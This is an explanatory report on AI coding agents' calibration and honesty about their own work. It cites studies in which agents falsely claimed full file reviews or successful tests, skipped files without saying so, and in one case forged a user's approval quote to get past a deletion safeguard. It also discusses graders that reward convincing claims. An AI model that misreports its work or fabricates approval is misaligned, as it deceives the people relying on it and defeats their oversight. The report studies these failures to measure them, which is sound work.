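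Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as goals became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

Claude also sorted 500,000 completed turns by why it had stopped and 500,000 interruptions by why the user had stepped in. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.) These were the most common reasons:

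| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what a vague or incomplete request meant | 13% | They could manage the rest without Claude | 7% |
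| To ask for passwords, tokens or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, on their own | 7% |
| To have the user approve an action first | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Anthropic infers that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

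### Why more questions need not mean better calibration

An agent may ask a question without doubting that it will succeed. An agent that offers a choice between two database designs may expect both to work, and one that asks for a password may be sure it can finish the task once it has the password. An agent that asks about a vague request is uncertain about what the user wants, which is different from being uncertain about whether it can do it.

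Anthropic also didn't compare the outcomes with what would have happened if the agents hadn't asked. A question that prevented a failure looks the same in the records as a needless question followed by a success. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, the researchers knew which questions an agent needed to ask because they had removed the missing information themselves.

An agent could ask questions twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones and still be unable to tell which attempts will fail. Suppose half of its tasks are simple and half are complex, and that without help it would fail 10% of the simple ones and 30% of the complex ones. It asks a question on 8% of simple tasks and 16% of complex ones, picked at random within each group. It would then ask on 14% of the tasks it would fail without help and 11.5% of those it would complete. As a predictor of failure, its questions would have an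 AUROC of about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Even the doubling may have a simpler cause. Complex tasks take more actions, so an agent with a fixed chance of asking before each action would ask more often on them. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and a model can learn that habit without estimating its chance of success.

The interruptions don't show how many necessary questions Claude failed to ask. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but some of those may have concerned things Claude had no reason to ask about. For a direct test, researchers could pick some of the agent's questions at random, have it estimate its chance of success without an answer, and let a copy of it continue without an answer. The results would show whether the estimates were accurate and whether the questions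 were necessary.

Anthropic sells the product it studied, Claude Code, and trained the model that classified the sessions. It also uses the results to argue against rules that would require human approval of every action. It lists many of the study's limits, but outsiders can't check the sessions. In a pilot that began the same month, Anthropic let outside groups, including the non-profit evaluator METR, write questions for Claude to answer about a sample of conversations. This gives the groups some influence over what to measure, but they still rely on Claude to read the conversations.

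### False reports and wrong forecasts

An agent's final message may include "I ran the tests and they all pass" or "I reviewed every file". These statements report past actions, and the agent's transcript can show that they are false. "This patch should fix the problem" is a forecast, because the agent doesn't yet know the outcome.

A user can detect a false report in a single case by comparing it with the log of the agent's actions. Detecting overconfidence takes many tasks, but the user can then recalibrate the agent's forecasts. Recalibration doesn't correct false reports. For example, a user who knows that an agent often claims to have read files it never opened still has to find out which files it skipped this time.

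The two errors can occur separately. One agent may read every file, truthfully say so, and still be too confident that it found every problem. Another may skip half the files, claim to have read them all, and happen to find every important problem.

False reports can also distort the user's own forecast. Suppose 60% of an agent's patches work, and the tests pass on every working patch and on 20% of the broken ones. If the agent truthfully reports that the tests passed, the chance the patch works rises to 88%. If the agent always reports a pass, whether or not it ran the tests, the chance stays at 60%. A user who believes that report will be overconfident, even if the agent never stated a probability.

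### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents make false reports about their own work. In its OverclaimBench test, an agent receives 100 to 519 files and must write a one-page brief, for example on the security of a billing service or on whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off. The prompt also asks the agent to say how it scoped its review.

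Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each of the five reviews 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code. Every proprietary model had room in its context window for all the files in any one review.

A file counted as read if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the agent's final message and saved report disclosed the unread files, failed to mention them, or falsely claimed a full review.

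| Model | Runs with unread files | Of these: claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
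| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Overall, the agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention what it had skipped, while Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it.

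An agent's claim that it had reviewed every file was therefore poor evidence that it had. Agents read from every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they also made the claim in all of the 366 runs, only 47% of the claims would be true.

The gaps were often substantial. In a second experiment, six of the models had to work without subagents (other agents the main one can delegate to). The averages imply that incomplete reviews in this experiment left about 23% of the files unread. In the main experiment, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

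These rates don't show how often agents make false reports in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the reviews mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### The problems that agents missed

In each set of files, the researchers planted one to four defects, such as a billing service storing full payment-card numbers. They then checked which defects each agent reported.

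| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read from every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read from every file. The false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. The 1.8-fold difference pools five reviews of different difficulty, so it doesn't measure how much skipping files would increase misses in any one review.

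Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed the most defects, but their reports were still safer to rely on because a reader knew that someone had to check the rest. Agents that truthfully reported a full review still missed almost a third of the defects. Some had read only part of each file, and others read a defect without recognising it. When the researchers gave a model a faulty proof to check, in some of its reports the model corrected the faulty step without saying so and stated that every step was justified.

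### Does the agent know that its report is false?

Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. An agent may lose track of which files it has opened and sincerely report that it read them all, which would be a kind of overconfidence about the past. The researchers didn't ask the agents how likely it was that they had read every file. If an agent claimed a full review in its final message but put that chance at 40% when asked, the message would have left out doubt that the agent could express.

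Agents may make such mistakes more easily when they delegate, because the main agent has to rely on what its subagents tell it. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. They conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. However, the share of all reviews that misled the user fell from 46% to about 31%.

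Training is another possible cause. If a grader sees only the final message, an agent can earn the same reward for convincingly claiming to have done the work as for doing it, and may earn less for admitting a gap. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to such graders, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. There was no version without the change to compare them with, so this doesn't show that the change had no effect. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to having skipped part of a task that was tedious but possible.

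### Rates from developers and real sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how often models gave false accounts of their work during training. A classifier flagged reinforcement-learning episodes in which the model's final account contradicted what it had done. In training environments the models shared, the rate was 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

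Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one Claude model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored it. Mythos 5.1 less often falsely claimed to have completed tasks than earlier models did. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the scenarios the researchers chose.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because that figure is a share of those episodes, it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

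OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding work, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest rate in the card's chart of misaligned behaviour is about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. That figure isn't specific to false claims of success.

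| Source | Setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Demanding file reviews, 12 models | Explicit false claim of a full review | 35.9% of runs |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | About 2% of sessions |
| Anthropic | Training of Mythos 5.1 | Clear-cut contradiction between report and actions | 0.18% of episodes |

The three rates are compatible, although the highest is about 200 times the lowest. Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews in which agents were likely to skip files, and counted a claim as false if the agent had missed even one file. Training episodes cover many kinds of task, and Anthropic's classifier ignored doubtful cases.

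The rate of attempts to get around restrictions also depends on whether it is measured per completion (a single response from the model) or per session. While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A long session can contain hundreds of completions. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of containing such an attempt, about 2% of sessions would contain at least one.
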